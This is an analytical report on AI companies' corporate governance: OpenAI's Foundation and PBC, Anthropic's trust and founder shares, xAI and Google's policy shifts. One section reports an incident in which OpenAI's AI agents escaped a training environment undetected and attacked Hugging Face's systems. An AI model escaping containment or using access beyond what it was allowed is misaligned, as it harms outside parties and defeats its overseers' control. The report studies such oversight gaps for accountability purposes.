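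By 2017, some investors were complaining publicly about Etsy's spending. In May the board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with Josh Silverman, and within two months the company had announced that it would cut more than a fifth of its jobs. On November 30 it said that it would not become a PBC and would let its certificate lapse.

Losing the certificate did not change the legal duties of Etsy's directors, because Etsy had never been a PBC. The job cuts are better evidence of pressure from investors, but Etsy made them while it was still certified, and cutting costs does not by itself conflict with helping people sell handmade goods.

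Etsy's conduct also changed at times when its certification status did not. In October 2013, while certified, it began allowing sellers to use outside manufacturers, which some sellers considered a betrayal of its original purpose. In 2019, after losing the certificate, it started paying to offset the carbon emissions from its deliveries.

xAI's record is even less visible. According to Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), Musk's lab incorporated in Nevada as an ordinary company in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation the next month. Its stated purpose was a "material positive impact on society and the environment." Nevada law also required it to publish a yearly report on its public impact, as The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* noted.

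xAI gave up this status in May 2024 without announcing it. From November 2024 it told a court, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, that it was a Nevada benefit corporation, and it did so again as late as May 2025. Outside lawyers missed the change too. After a funding round that valued xAI at $50 billion, Farrell Fritz's *From Algorithms to Altruism* asked whether investors had overlooked the risks of its benefit corporation structure. By then the structure no longer existed.

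If outsiders noticed no difference for a year after xAI gave up its benefit corporation status, the status had probably done little to influence the company's conduct.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asks experts to grade the leading AI companies on safety. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI received a failing grade and fell from fourth place to seventh. But xAI had dropped its benefit corporation status two years earlier and had since merged with SpaceX. Its rank also depends on how much its competitors improve, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same edition.

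Google changed a promise rather than its legal form, since it has been part of an ordinary stock corporation throughout. Its 2018 AI principles listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list on February 4, 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security.

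That July, the Pentagon announced AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Google's 2018 principles had allowed military work that did not involve weapons, so its contract did not necessarily violate them. Still, Google had given up a specific restriction and was seeking more work from the customer its employees had objected to in 2018.

This is the strongest evidence of drift in the three cases when judged against the 2018 principles. It is weaker when judged against Google DeepMind's broad mission of building AI responsibly to benefit humanity, because people disagree about whether arming democracies serves that mission. The specific promise made the change easy to see but did not prevent it, and no stockholder or regulator had to approve the new policy.

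Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, like Google, reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, a change that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers consider a growing source of harm. Meta is an ordinary corporation, Anthropic is a PBC, and a nonprofit controls OpenAI. Because companies with such different legal forms made similar changes within about two years, common pressures such as government demand and competition are a more likely explanation than any one form.

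### The AI Now comparison

Lévesque's November 2026 report for AI Now examines Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic more systematically. The three companies have different business structures but very similar stated missions, all of which promise to benefit humanity. Lévesque compares each company's conduct with its own promises.

The report finds that the structures alone do not hold the companies to their missions. The three companies started with different arrangements but "all ultimately move to the beat of the market," and when mission and money conflict, they choose money. Lévesque attributes this to the cost of training and running AI models, which forces every lab to keep raising capital. The report therefore looks for outside ways to hold the companies to their missions, including the securities laws that apply once a company is publicly listed.

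The companies' shared retreat from military bans fits this conclusion well. But the claim that they always choose money is very strong, and it has at least one possible exception. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, despite pressure from the Pentagon. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon during the same dispute.

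Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* suggests that governance may help explain the different responses. It describes both companies as controlled by nonprofits, which is inaccurate for Anthropic, since the LTBT is a trust with the power to elect directors. Governance is a possible explanation, but Anthropic's leaders may instead have had firmer views or expected the refusal to impress customers and employees. Crediting the structure would require evidence that the trustees, or the directors they elected, influenced the decision.

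The companies' safety practices also differ more than Lévesque's conclusion might suggest. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic received the best score in every category, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also ranked in the top three. The institute credited Anthropic with openness about its risk assessments, a relatively well-developed safety framework and substantial spending on safety research.

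These grades are not independent evidence about legal form, because company structure is one of the indicators the institute gives its reviewers. A lab with an unusual structure may get a better grade partly for having it. The grades can also change when the structure does not. By the summer of 2026 OpenAI had taken the lead in risk assessment because it used a broader set of tests and worked more with outside testers, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had changed its legal form since December.

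### Separating legal form from the market

Three companies are too few to isolate the effect of legal form. Even if a fair ranking of their conduct put Google last, as supporters of mission-based structures would predict, a random ranking would do the same one time in three.

The companies differ in many other ways. Google DeepMind belongs to a company that makes large profits from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic have had to raise money from outsiders. They also have different leaders, customers and histories. With only three companies and so many differences between them, any gap in their conduct has several possible explanations.

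A lab's legal form and its conduct may also both result from its founders' values. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns and then chose a structure that reflected them. They might have run an ordinary corporation just as cautiously. The structure could matter more later, if their successors care less about safety, but a comparison made while the founders are still in charge cannot show this.

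In principle, the effects of the three companies' legal forms are less difficult to identify because all three face the same market. However, strong competitive pressure can hide a real but modest effect. A structure that would lead a board to delay a model by six months in a calm market might make no visible difference when a competitor is about to release a similar one. Similar conduct would then show that the structure was too weak for current conditions, but not that it had no effect.

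The companies also react to one another. If Anthropic delays a model, Google may gain customers, and if Google then releases its own model early, Anthropic has less reason to wait. One lab's legal form can therefore affect its competitors' behavior, which makes those competitors a flawed comparison group.

A better test would follow one lab through a change of legal form and examine decisions in which safety required a clear commercial sacrifice, such as delaying a release or rejecting a contract. Board minutes would show whether the directors discussed their legal duties or only their competitors. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring comes closest to such a test, but the attorneys general imposed safety conditions at the same time, so any later change in its conduct could be due to those conditions rather than the new legal form.

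## OpenAI's nonprofit control of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI has had three structures since 2015, and in December 2024 it announced another that it never adopted. The nonprofit first did the research itself, then managed a company that did the research, and since October 2025 has chosen the board of a public benefit corporation. The 2025 change reduced the nonprofit's power over the business and greatly increased its reported ownership stake.

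### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began as a single nonprofit corporation. Its directors ran the lab and owed their duties to its charitable purpose, and no investor had a claim on its earnings.

When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, the nonprofit kept full control over how the subsidiary was managed. It owned OpenAI GP LLC, the company that ran the subsidiary. Not For Private Gain, the coalition that wrote to the attorneys general in 2025, contrasts this with a majority stockholder, who can elect directors but cannot give them orders. OpenAI's nonprofit board could itself decide whether the subsidiary released a model, and the subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit.

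This arrangement also let the attorneys general oversee the business indirectly, because they supervised the charity directors who ran it. In principle, an attorney general could have gone to court over a commercial decision that damaged the mission.

Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites a 2023 press report that put the nonprofit's ordinary stake at about 2 percent. OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit would govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI.

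### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that a new PBC would "run and control" its business. The nonprofit would hire its own staff and fund charitable work in health care, education and science. It would own shares in the PBC but have only a minority stockholder's powers. Press reports valued its proposed stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain estimates was 9 to 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation.

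Under this plan, the people running the lab would have had, at most, to balance the mission against stockholders' returns. OpenAI had not even committed to naming the mission as the PBC's public benefit. The attorneys general would have lost nearly all their influence over the business, because they supervise charities, not the companies in which charities own shares.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes this decision to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI gave a similar account, mentioning talks with both offices and advice from civic leaders.

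OpenAI still planned to replace the profit caps with ordinary stock. Altman told employees that the company needed hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power and might eventually need trillions. He also wrote that the caps had made sense when one lab seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not now that there were many strong competitors. Competition explains why investors would resist a cap, since they could put their money into a lab without one, but not why the public should give up its claim on extraordinary profits if OpenAI earned them anyway.

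Not For Private Gain warned that month that the power to choose directors would not be enough, because a PBC's directors have the same balancing duty whoever appoints them. The nonprofit could dismiss a board for putting profit first, but the new directors might make the same decision. The coalition asked the attorneys general to require a PBC charter that put the mission first in every decision. The final deal required this only for decisions about safety and security.

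### What the nonprofit gained and gave up

OpenAI completed the change, which it calls a recapitalization, on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26 percent of the new PBC, a stake worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

Whether this was a good trade for the nonprofit depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have taken effect once the company had paid out $1 trillion. If it eventually paid out $500 billion, a 2 percent stake would have brought the nonprofit $10 billion, while a 26 percent stake would bring it $130 billion. If it paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $4 trillion under the old rules but would get $1.3 trillion under the new ones. The real caps were more complicated,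 and OpenAI had not published their details by November 2025.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to get more shares later. It pays off if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company's value would have to rise from about $500 billion to over $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed when caution would serve the public better.

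The nonprofit also lost its special claim on AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models now runs through 2032 and includes any human-level AI OpenAI creates.

| Structure | Who runs the lab | What directors must put first | Nonprofit's economic share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit, 2015–2019 | The nonprofit's board | The mission | All assets, for charitable use only |
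| Capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | The nonprofit's board, through a company it owned | The mission | About 2% by one report, plus all profits above the caps |
| December 2024 plan, never adopted | The PBC's board, which the nonprofit would not control | Nothing: directors would balance | Reportedly about $30 billion in stock |
| PBC under the Foundation, since October 2025 | The PBC's board, which the Foundation appoints | The mission on safety and security; otherwise directors balance | 26% at closing, plus a warrant |

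### Appointing and removing the PBC's directors

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI's nonprofit sets out the terms on which the state would not object. Under it, the Foundation holds Class N common stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors.

The Foundation can also remove directors, but it shares that power with other stockholders. Not For Private Gain reports that the PBC's charter lets stockholders dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, though stockholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If each share carries one vote on removal, the other stockholders would have needed about nine-tenths of their combined votes to reach two-thirds at closing. The Foundation would then choose the replacement, so investors would find it hard to take over the board. The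 threat of removal could still make a director more attentive to investors.

The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the company or its material assets, or, with narrow exceptions, issue other shares that can vote for directors. These rights last only while the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, and the Foundation's board decides whether to give them up.

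### Safety and security decisions

The PBC's charter must require its directors to "consider only the Mission", and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. On everything else, such as prices, hiring and acquisitions, they balance the usual three interests of a PBC.

The directors, then, must not consider the $2 billion that stockholders would earn from a model when deciding whether it is safe enough to release. This duty is stricter than the one Delaware law imposes on other PBCs. But a director could still argue, as a charity's directors could, that the revenue would serve the mission.

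The rule's effect also depends on what counts as a safety decision. The memorandum doesn't define the term, except to include everything the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee decides. If the directors must choose between using scarce computing power for a new product or for safety research, they could treat the choice as a safety question, where profit is irrelevant, or as an ordinary budget question, where it counts. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not clearly covering lobbying, where a lab's commercial interests can also conflict with its mission.

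The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the PBC. It can order safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems," even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit a release. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC must give the committee an effective right to approve the PBC's safety and security actions. A September 2024 board resolution describes the committee's authority more fully, but OpenAI had not published it by November 2025.

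The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the PBC's. The memorandum does not apply this restriction to the other members, so they may also be directors of the company whose models they review. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired the committee since before the restructuring. The chair can attend all the PBC's board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

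### Who can enforce the agreements

California's memorandum is between the attorney general and the nonprofit, and the PBC is not a separate party. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither party can end the agreement without the other's consent. The memorandum gives users, employees and the public no role in enforcing it.

Delaware Attorney General Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection after securing similar commitments. She represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits in disputes over the nonprofits' duties, and her department describes the OpenAI Foundation's beneficiaries as "all of humanity." This role gives her only indirect authority over the PBC. If the PBC's directors ignored safety, she could ask why the Foundation had not removed them.

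The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The period begins only once the attorney general has all the material facts, and the nonprofit pays for any outside experts the office hires. The notice requirement does not give the attorney general a veto, so one who objected would have about three weeks to persuade the Foundation's board or go to court.

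The notice provision does not specifically mention the Foundation giving up its Class N shares. A court would probably treat giving them up as a change of control, because the Foundation would lose its power to appoint the board, but clearer wording would have removed the doubt.

| Term | Who can act if OpenAI breaks it |
| --- | --- |
| The Foundation appoints and can remove PBC directors | The Foundation, as holder of the Class N shares; either attorney general |
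| PBC directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The Foundation, by removing them; stockholders with a large enough stake, by suing; the attorneys general, by acting against the Foundation |
| The safety committee can halt a release | The Foundation, under its contract with the PBC; the attorneys general, if the committee neglects its duty |
| At least two directors serve only the nonprofit | Either attorney general |
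| Advance notice of major changes | Either attorney general, though the 21-day period is in California's agreement |

The memorandum also requires some routine supervision. Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet California's lawyers twice a year, and senior PBC staff must be available every quarter. The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law would not otherwise require. A small charity office can check specific promises like these much more easily than it can check a duty to benefit humanity.

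### Nearly identical boards

When the restructuring closed, all of the Foundation's eight directors except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI says it chose this overlap "to avoid fragmented governance" and to help the mission and the business advance together.

The Foundation's board has since grown to 11, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that grades the company's first year under the agreements. David Vélez and Robin Vince, both bank executives, joined both boards in July 2026. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined only the Foundation's board on September 9. These three and the eight original directors listed by OpenAI add up to 11. By this count, nine people sit on both boards.

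Delaware and California both required a second nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring, and Christiano's appointment came about seven weeks before that deadline. It clearly satisfies Delaware's condition that two directors stay off the PBC's board. California requires that "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee chair serve only the nonprofit, and a strict reading could require someone who was already a director in October 2025. But even the *Report Card*, which treats the appointment as partly a public relations move, accepts that it met the requirement.

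*Not For Private Gain* had recommended appointing a new director with relevant expertise, and Christiano fits that description better than any director already on the board except Kolter. But two directors cannot outvote the other nine. If the PBC's board approved a dangerous model and the Foundation had to decide whether to dismiss the directors responsible, nine of the 11 people voting would be voting on their own dismissal.

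OpenAI has some reason to worry about fragmented governance. In November 2023, a board that was poorly informed about its staff and investors dismissed Altman and had to reverse itself within days. Directors who sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the PBC at least know the business. But Hansmann and Thomsen studied Danish foundations and found better results where the foundation kept its distance from the company. Nonvoting observers on the PBC's board could also give the nonprofit much of the same information.

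To manage these dual loyalties, the memorandum requires annual training for directors who serve on both boards. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training. It may help directors notice which duty applies to a decision, but it cannot provide independent review of decisions they have already made in their other role.

### Directors with interests in other companies

The *Report Card* also objects to business deals between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders have a stake, some of which became public through Musk's lawsuit. The campaign says OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras. The campaign puts Altman's stake in Helion Energy, a fusion company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI, at about $1.7 billion.

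Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, also runs Sierra, an AI company and OpenAI business partner. The campaign says Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. It also says that a House committee is investigating and that ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

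These interests create an obvious temptation, but they do not show that OpenAI paid too much or that anyone acted disloyally. Cerebras may have offered the best chips available. The PBC then had five other directors who could have approved the contract. If they did so in good faith and with full information, SB 21 would protect the deal from most stockholder lawsuits. Evidence of self-dealing would have to come from the price, the competing offers and the record of who took part in the decision.

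The California memorandum requires "robust" policies on conflicts of interest but doesn't ban dealings of this kind. It also requires most PBC directors to be independent, meaning they don't work for OpenAI and have no interest that could compromise their judgment. The PBC's own board decides who qualifies. OpenAI describes both Taylor and D'Angelo as independent.

Even if both directors failed the test, the PBC could still meet the requirement, because excluding them and Altman would leave six of the nine directors who sit on both boards. The classification matters more for the PBC's audit, pay and nominating committees, which may include only independent directors. The attorney general could challenge a doubtful classification, but would first need to know about the director's interests.

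### The Hugging Face incident and California's lawsuit

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The *Report Card* says that OpenAI did not detect the escape and that, shortly before the escape, it had dissolved its Preparedness team, which studied severe risks. The campaign counts this as the fourth safety team OpenAI had closed in about two years.

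OpenAI later disclosed several other safety incidents. It wrote to California's governor in support of stronger rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. The campaign fairly objects that OpenAI's own reforms remain voluntary, though supporting a binding law is one way to address that criticism.

The memorandum has no term requiring the Foundation to give the safety committee proper staff and resources, although the campaign claims it does. It does let the Foundation demand reasonable help from the PBC free of charge, including staff and access to models, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. If the committee lacked the people to supervise OpenAI's training runs, the Foundation could have asked the PBC for more.

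Under the memorandum, the mission that counts is the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and that mission had to stay the same through the restructuring. Delaware's summary of it still includes the safe development and distribution of AGI, so the campaign's charge that OpenAI removed safety from its mission also needs qualification. A shorter statement elsewhere may reflect the company's emphasis, but it does not change the directors' legal duties.

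Bonta's office opened a formal investigation of the incident and had subpoenaed OpenAI by the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued on November 16 (Holtzclaw, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026). It alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

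Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety and of being a public nuisance. The state could make the same kinds of claims against an ordinary stock corporation. They also differ from a charitable-trust case over the assets OpenAI moved out of its nonprofit in 2019. The suit therefore shows that Attorney General Bonta is willing to take OpenAI to court, but not that the nonprofit structure made this easier.

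The incident exposes a weakness in relying on the power to halt a release, because the agents did their damage during training, before any release. The committee also has authority over model development, so it could have ordered better monitoring. But a committee that meets periodically will find it easier to judge a planned release than to notice a problem in one of many training runs.

### The Foundation's money and a possible listing

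The Foundation's assets grew from about $14 million at the start of 2025 to about $167 billion at the end, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). By that estimate, it is the largest charity in the United States. Its year-end assets consisted of about $140.2 billion in PBC equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares.

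The Foundation can spend very little of this today. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, or roughly 0.02 percent of its year-end assets, though it had owned the new stock for only two months. Over eight months of 2026, it approved $1 billion in grants and has paid out several hundred million dollars of that, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. When the restructuring closed, OpenAI announced that the Foundation would eventually commit $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI.

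The Foundation's wealth gives it a reason to hesitate before using its powers. If halting a release lowered the PBC's value by 10 percent, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion at the end-of-2025 valuation, which it could regard as money taken from medical research. The rule on safety decisions should prevent the PBC's directors from considering this loss. But the Foundation's directors have only a general duty to the mission, and they could plausibly see both the grants and the safety of the model as part of it.

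OpenAI filed a confidential draft prospectus for a stock listing in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The company said it announced the filing because it expected a leak, and that it had not decided when to go public, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*. Altman has since ruled out a listing in 2026.

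A listing would not in itself affect the Foundation's Class N rights, although selling new shares would reduce the Foundation's percentage of the ordinary stock. A listing would also make it much easier for shareholders to sue over the balancing duty, because the minimum holding needed to sue would fall from 2 percent of the company, or about $17 billion in shares at the June valuation, to $2 million. OpenAI would also have to report its dealings with its directors' and executives' other companies in regular public filings.

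### Whether the nonprofit is really in control

OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* calls the arrangement "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry." Not For Private Gain considers the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. It gives the most weight to the mission's precedence in safety decisions, the committee's power to halt a release and the Foundation's power to choose the PBC's board.

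The *Report Card* is much harsher, arguing that it "was never realistic" to expect such a structure to put the mission before profit. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the restructuring "impermissible" because it subordinated the nonprofit to the business. These critics compare the deal with what a charity should do, while Not For Private Gain mainly compares it with what OpenAI first proposed, so some of their disagreement is about which standard to apply, not about the facts.

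Not For Private Gain shares the critics' main worry. It says the Foundation's power over the PBC's board would be "effectively meaningless" if the directors on both boards were loyal primarily to the PBC. In that case, the Foundation's Class N shares would mostly protect those directors from Microsoft and other large investors. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defense against Musk's takeover bid. The Class N shares could also serve the mission, but this history is a reason not to treat them as proof of devotion to it.

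The Foundation has some real control over the PBC. Without its consent, investors cannot appoint a PBC director, sell the company or rewrite its mission, and the safety committee has a power that no committee at an ordinary corporation would hold on behalf of a charity. But the people who would have to use that control against the PBC are largely the same people who govern it. The safety committee is the more credible check, since its chair does not serve the PBC and its decisions do not require nine directors to vote against a company they also govern.

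The best evidence of how the structure works would be the committee's record of which releases it reviewed, what it asked OpenAI to change and whether it ever refused a release. The agreements require an annual public report on the mission but do not require OpenAI to publish the committee's decisions. Not For Private Gain has urged the attorneys general to make the committee document its reasons at the time of each important decision. Those records, even if unpublished, would let the two offices check whether the members had considered only the mission.

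## Anthropic's trust and founder-controlled shares

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) that chooses most of its directors, rather than a nonprofit parent. The trustees are separate from the board, which avoids the overlap that weakens the OpenAI Foundation. But since Anthropic listed its stock in November 2026, its seven founders have controlled the ordinary stockholder vote through a single share. With employees' help, they may be able to override the trust.

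### Five classes of stock

Anthropic described this structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26. The final prospectus in November kept the same division of votes, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T (one share) | The LTBT | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
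| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| A | Public investors and others, including the founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The general vote decides most stockholder questions, including who fills the three board seats that the trust does not control. The Class F share keeps 50.1 percent of that vote however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The seven founders together own a little under a tenth of the company but can outvote everyone else. Each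 has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock. They would still have a majority of the vote after doing so, because a founder can give away as much as 98 percent and keep a say over the Class F share.

Class N stock keeps votes from Anthropic's suppliers. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the stock and Google 13.4 percent. In a private sale alongside the offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of Class N stock to seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. Zinner notes that suppliers also have contractual rights, for example over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing. They could therefore still put pressure on the company, although there is no sign that any has done so.

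### Electing directors

The trust needs a further approval to fill one of its four seats. Without that approval, it could fill only three, and its directors would need at least one other director's support to win a vote of the full board.

The founders' share determines who fills the remaining three seats. If all seven founders are still members of the company that holds the share, four of them must agree on how to vote it. If they cannot agree, its votes are generally divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so public investors might decide an election (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Otherwise, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote, Anthropic warns in its filing.

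The trust can lose its board majority when a seat falls vacant. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust made up a majority of the board, in a statement quoted by the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). This left the trust's appointees as three of the six remaining directors, and the charter in force at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. The trustees could have restored their majority by appointing someone, so the gap reflects how slowly they acted more than any limit on their legal powers.

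The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. An investor might need several elections to replace the directors outside the trust's control, and would still not have a majority of the board. The trust's Class T share has no expiration date.

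### Appointing and removing trustees

The trust has five positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic issued the final prospectus. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

The existing trustees, not the stockholders, choose new trustees by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The simplest way to remove a trustee is therefore to let the term run out. Three of the four current trustees make a majority, so a trustee who lost the others' confidence could presumably be gone within a year without anyone having to prove misconduct.

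Critics of nonprofit boards object to this kind of self-selection. According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees hold no equity and are independent of the company's management and investors. They cannot profit from approving a risky model, but they also have no financial reason to watch the company closely.

Anthropic has some opportunity to influence the choice of trustees. Anthropic has said that the trustees consult the company when selecting new members, and they must give advance notice to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Daniela Amodei, a founder who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent, but Amodei can serve because Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company," a status it has because the trust can elect most of the board.

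### Overriding the trust

The lawyers who designed the trust included what they called a "failsafe" for investors, under which a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The required majority would grow over time, because the lawyers expected the company to need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

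AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examined an earlier version of the charter and quoted two sets of thresholds from it. Under the first, holders of at least 85 percent of the general voting power had to agree, not counting the trust's shares. The alternative required separate approval from three groups:

- the founders, voting their own common stock
- holders of at least 50 percent of the Series A preferred stock, which Anthropic sold to early investors
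- holders of at least 75 percent of the voting power of the other preferred stock

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* treats these thresholds only as a possible match for the failsafe. The thresholds protected the trust's rights in the charter, but the trust also depended on a separate agreement that Anthropic had not published. If stockholders could easily rewrite that agreement, the charter's protections would have been little help.

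By October 2026, the charter gave stockholders no way to override the trust on their own. Converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. loops therefore presumed that any power to dissolve the trust without its consent was in the unpublished agreement. Anthropic filed that agreement with its prospectus later that month.

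In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This would explain why Anthropic created Class E. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees would get special stock to cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

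If Mowshowitz is right, the power to override the trust has largely moved from investors to the people who run and staff the company. Under the 85 percent rule, outside investors with more than 15 percent of the votes could have blocked a change. Now Amazon and Google have no ordinary vote, and nobody can win the general vote against the founders if they vote together.

Anthropic's employees may be able to use their votes to help decide a dispute over control of the company, as OpenAI's employees did in November 2023 by threatening to leave. Suppose the trust elects directors who want to hold back a profitable model, and the founders ask employees to help them overrule it. Employees who own stock would lose money if the model stayed unreleased, so many might agree. But if enough of them thought the model was dangerous, they could refuse and stop the founders from overruling the trust.

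### Selling the company

Delaware law generally requires a company's board to approve a merger before stockholders vote on it. If the trust's four directors voted together, they could stop a sale. The stockholder vote normally requires a majority of all the votes stockholders could cast, so the founders' votes alone could approve or defeat a merger.

Public investors can neither force nor prevent a sale. Suppose a competitor offers $120 for shares that trade at $90. Even if every Class A holder wants to accept, the founders can reject the offer because Class A holders have only 49.9 percent of the votes. Class A holders also cannot block a sale that the board and the founders support, even if the buyer has a poor safety record.

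The Class F share has no claim on the sale price, so a buyer would pay the founders only for their other stock. This gives them less reason to sell than if the share itself were valuable. If the founders themselves made a deal with Anthropic, their majority would probably make them controlling stockholders, and SB 21 could protect the deal if independent directors approved it.

The charter in force before the listing also required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain steps, including the transfer of a majority of its shares or of a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could use that time to persuade their directors to object, or to replace those directors.

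Anthropic also planned for the possibility of someone with no commitment to its mission gaining control of the Class T share. Even then, Anthropic's directors would have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. That protection is fairly weak, because the new holder could choose most of the directors, who decide how to balance the public benefit against profit.

### What trustees owe, and who can enforce it

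The LTBT is a purpose trust, meaning that it exists to pursue a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. According to Anthropic's prospectus, that purpose is to help ensure that the company "responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation." The trustees therefore do not have to put safety before profit in every decision. The directors they elect do not have to either, since they owe the same three-way balancing duty as the rest of the board, and they are not bound to follow the trustees' instructions. At OpenAI, by contrast, the PBC's directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions.

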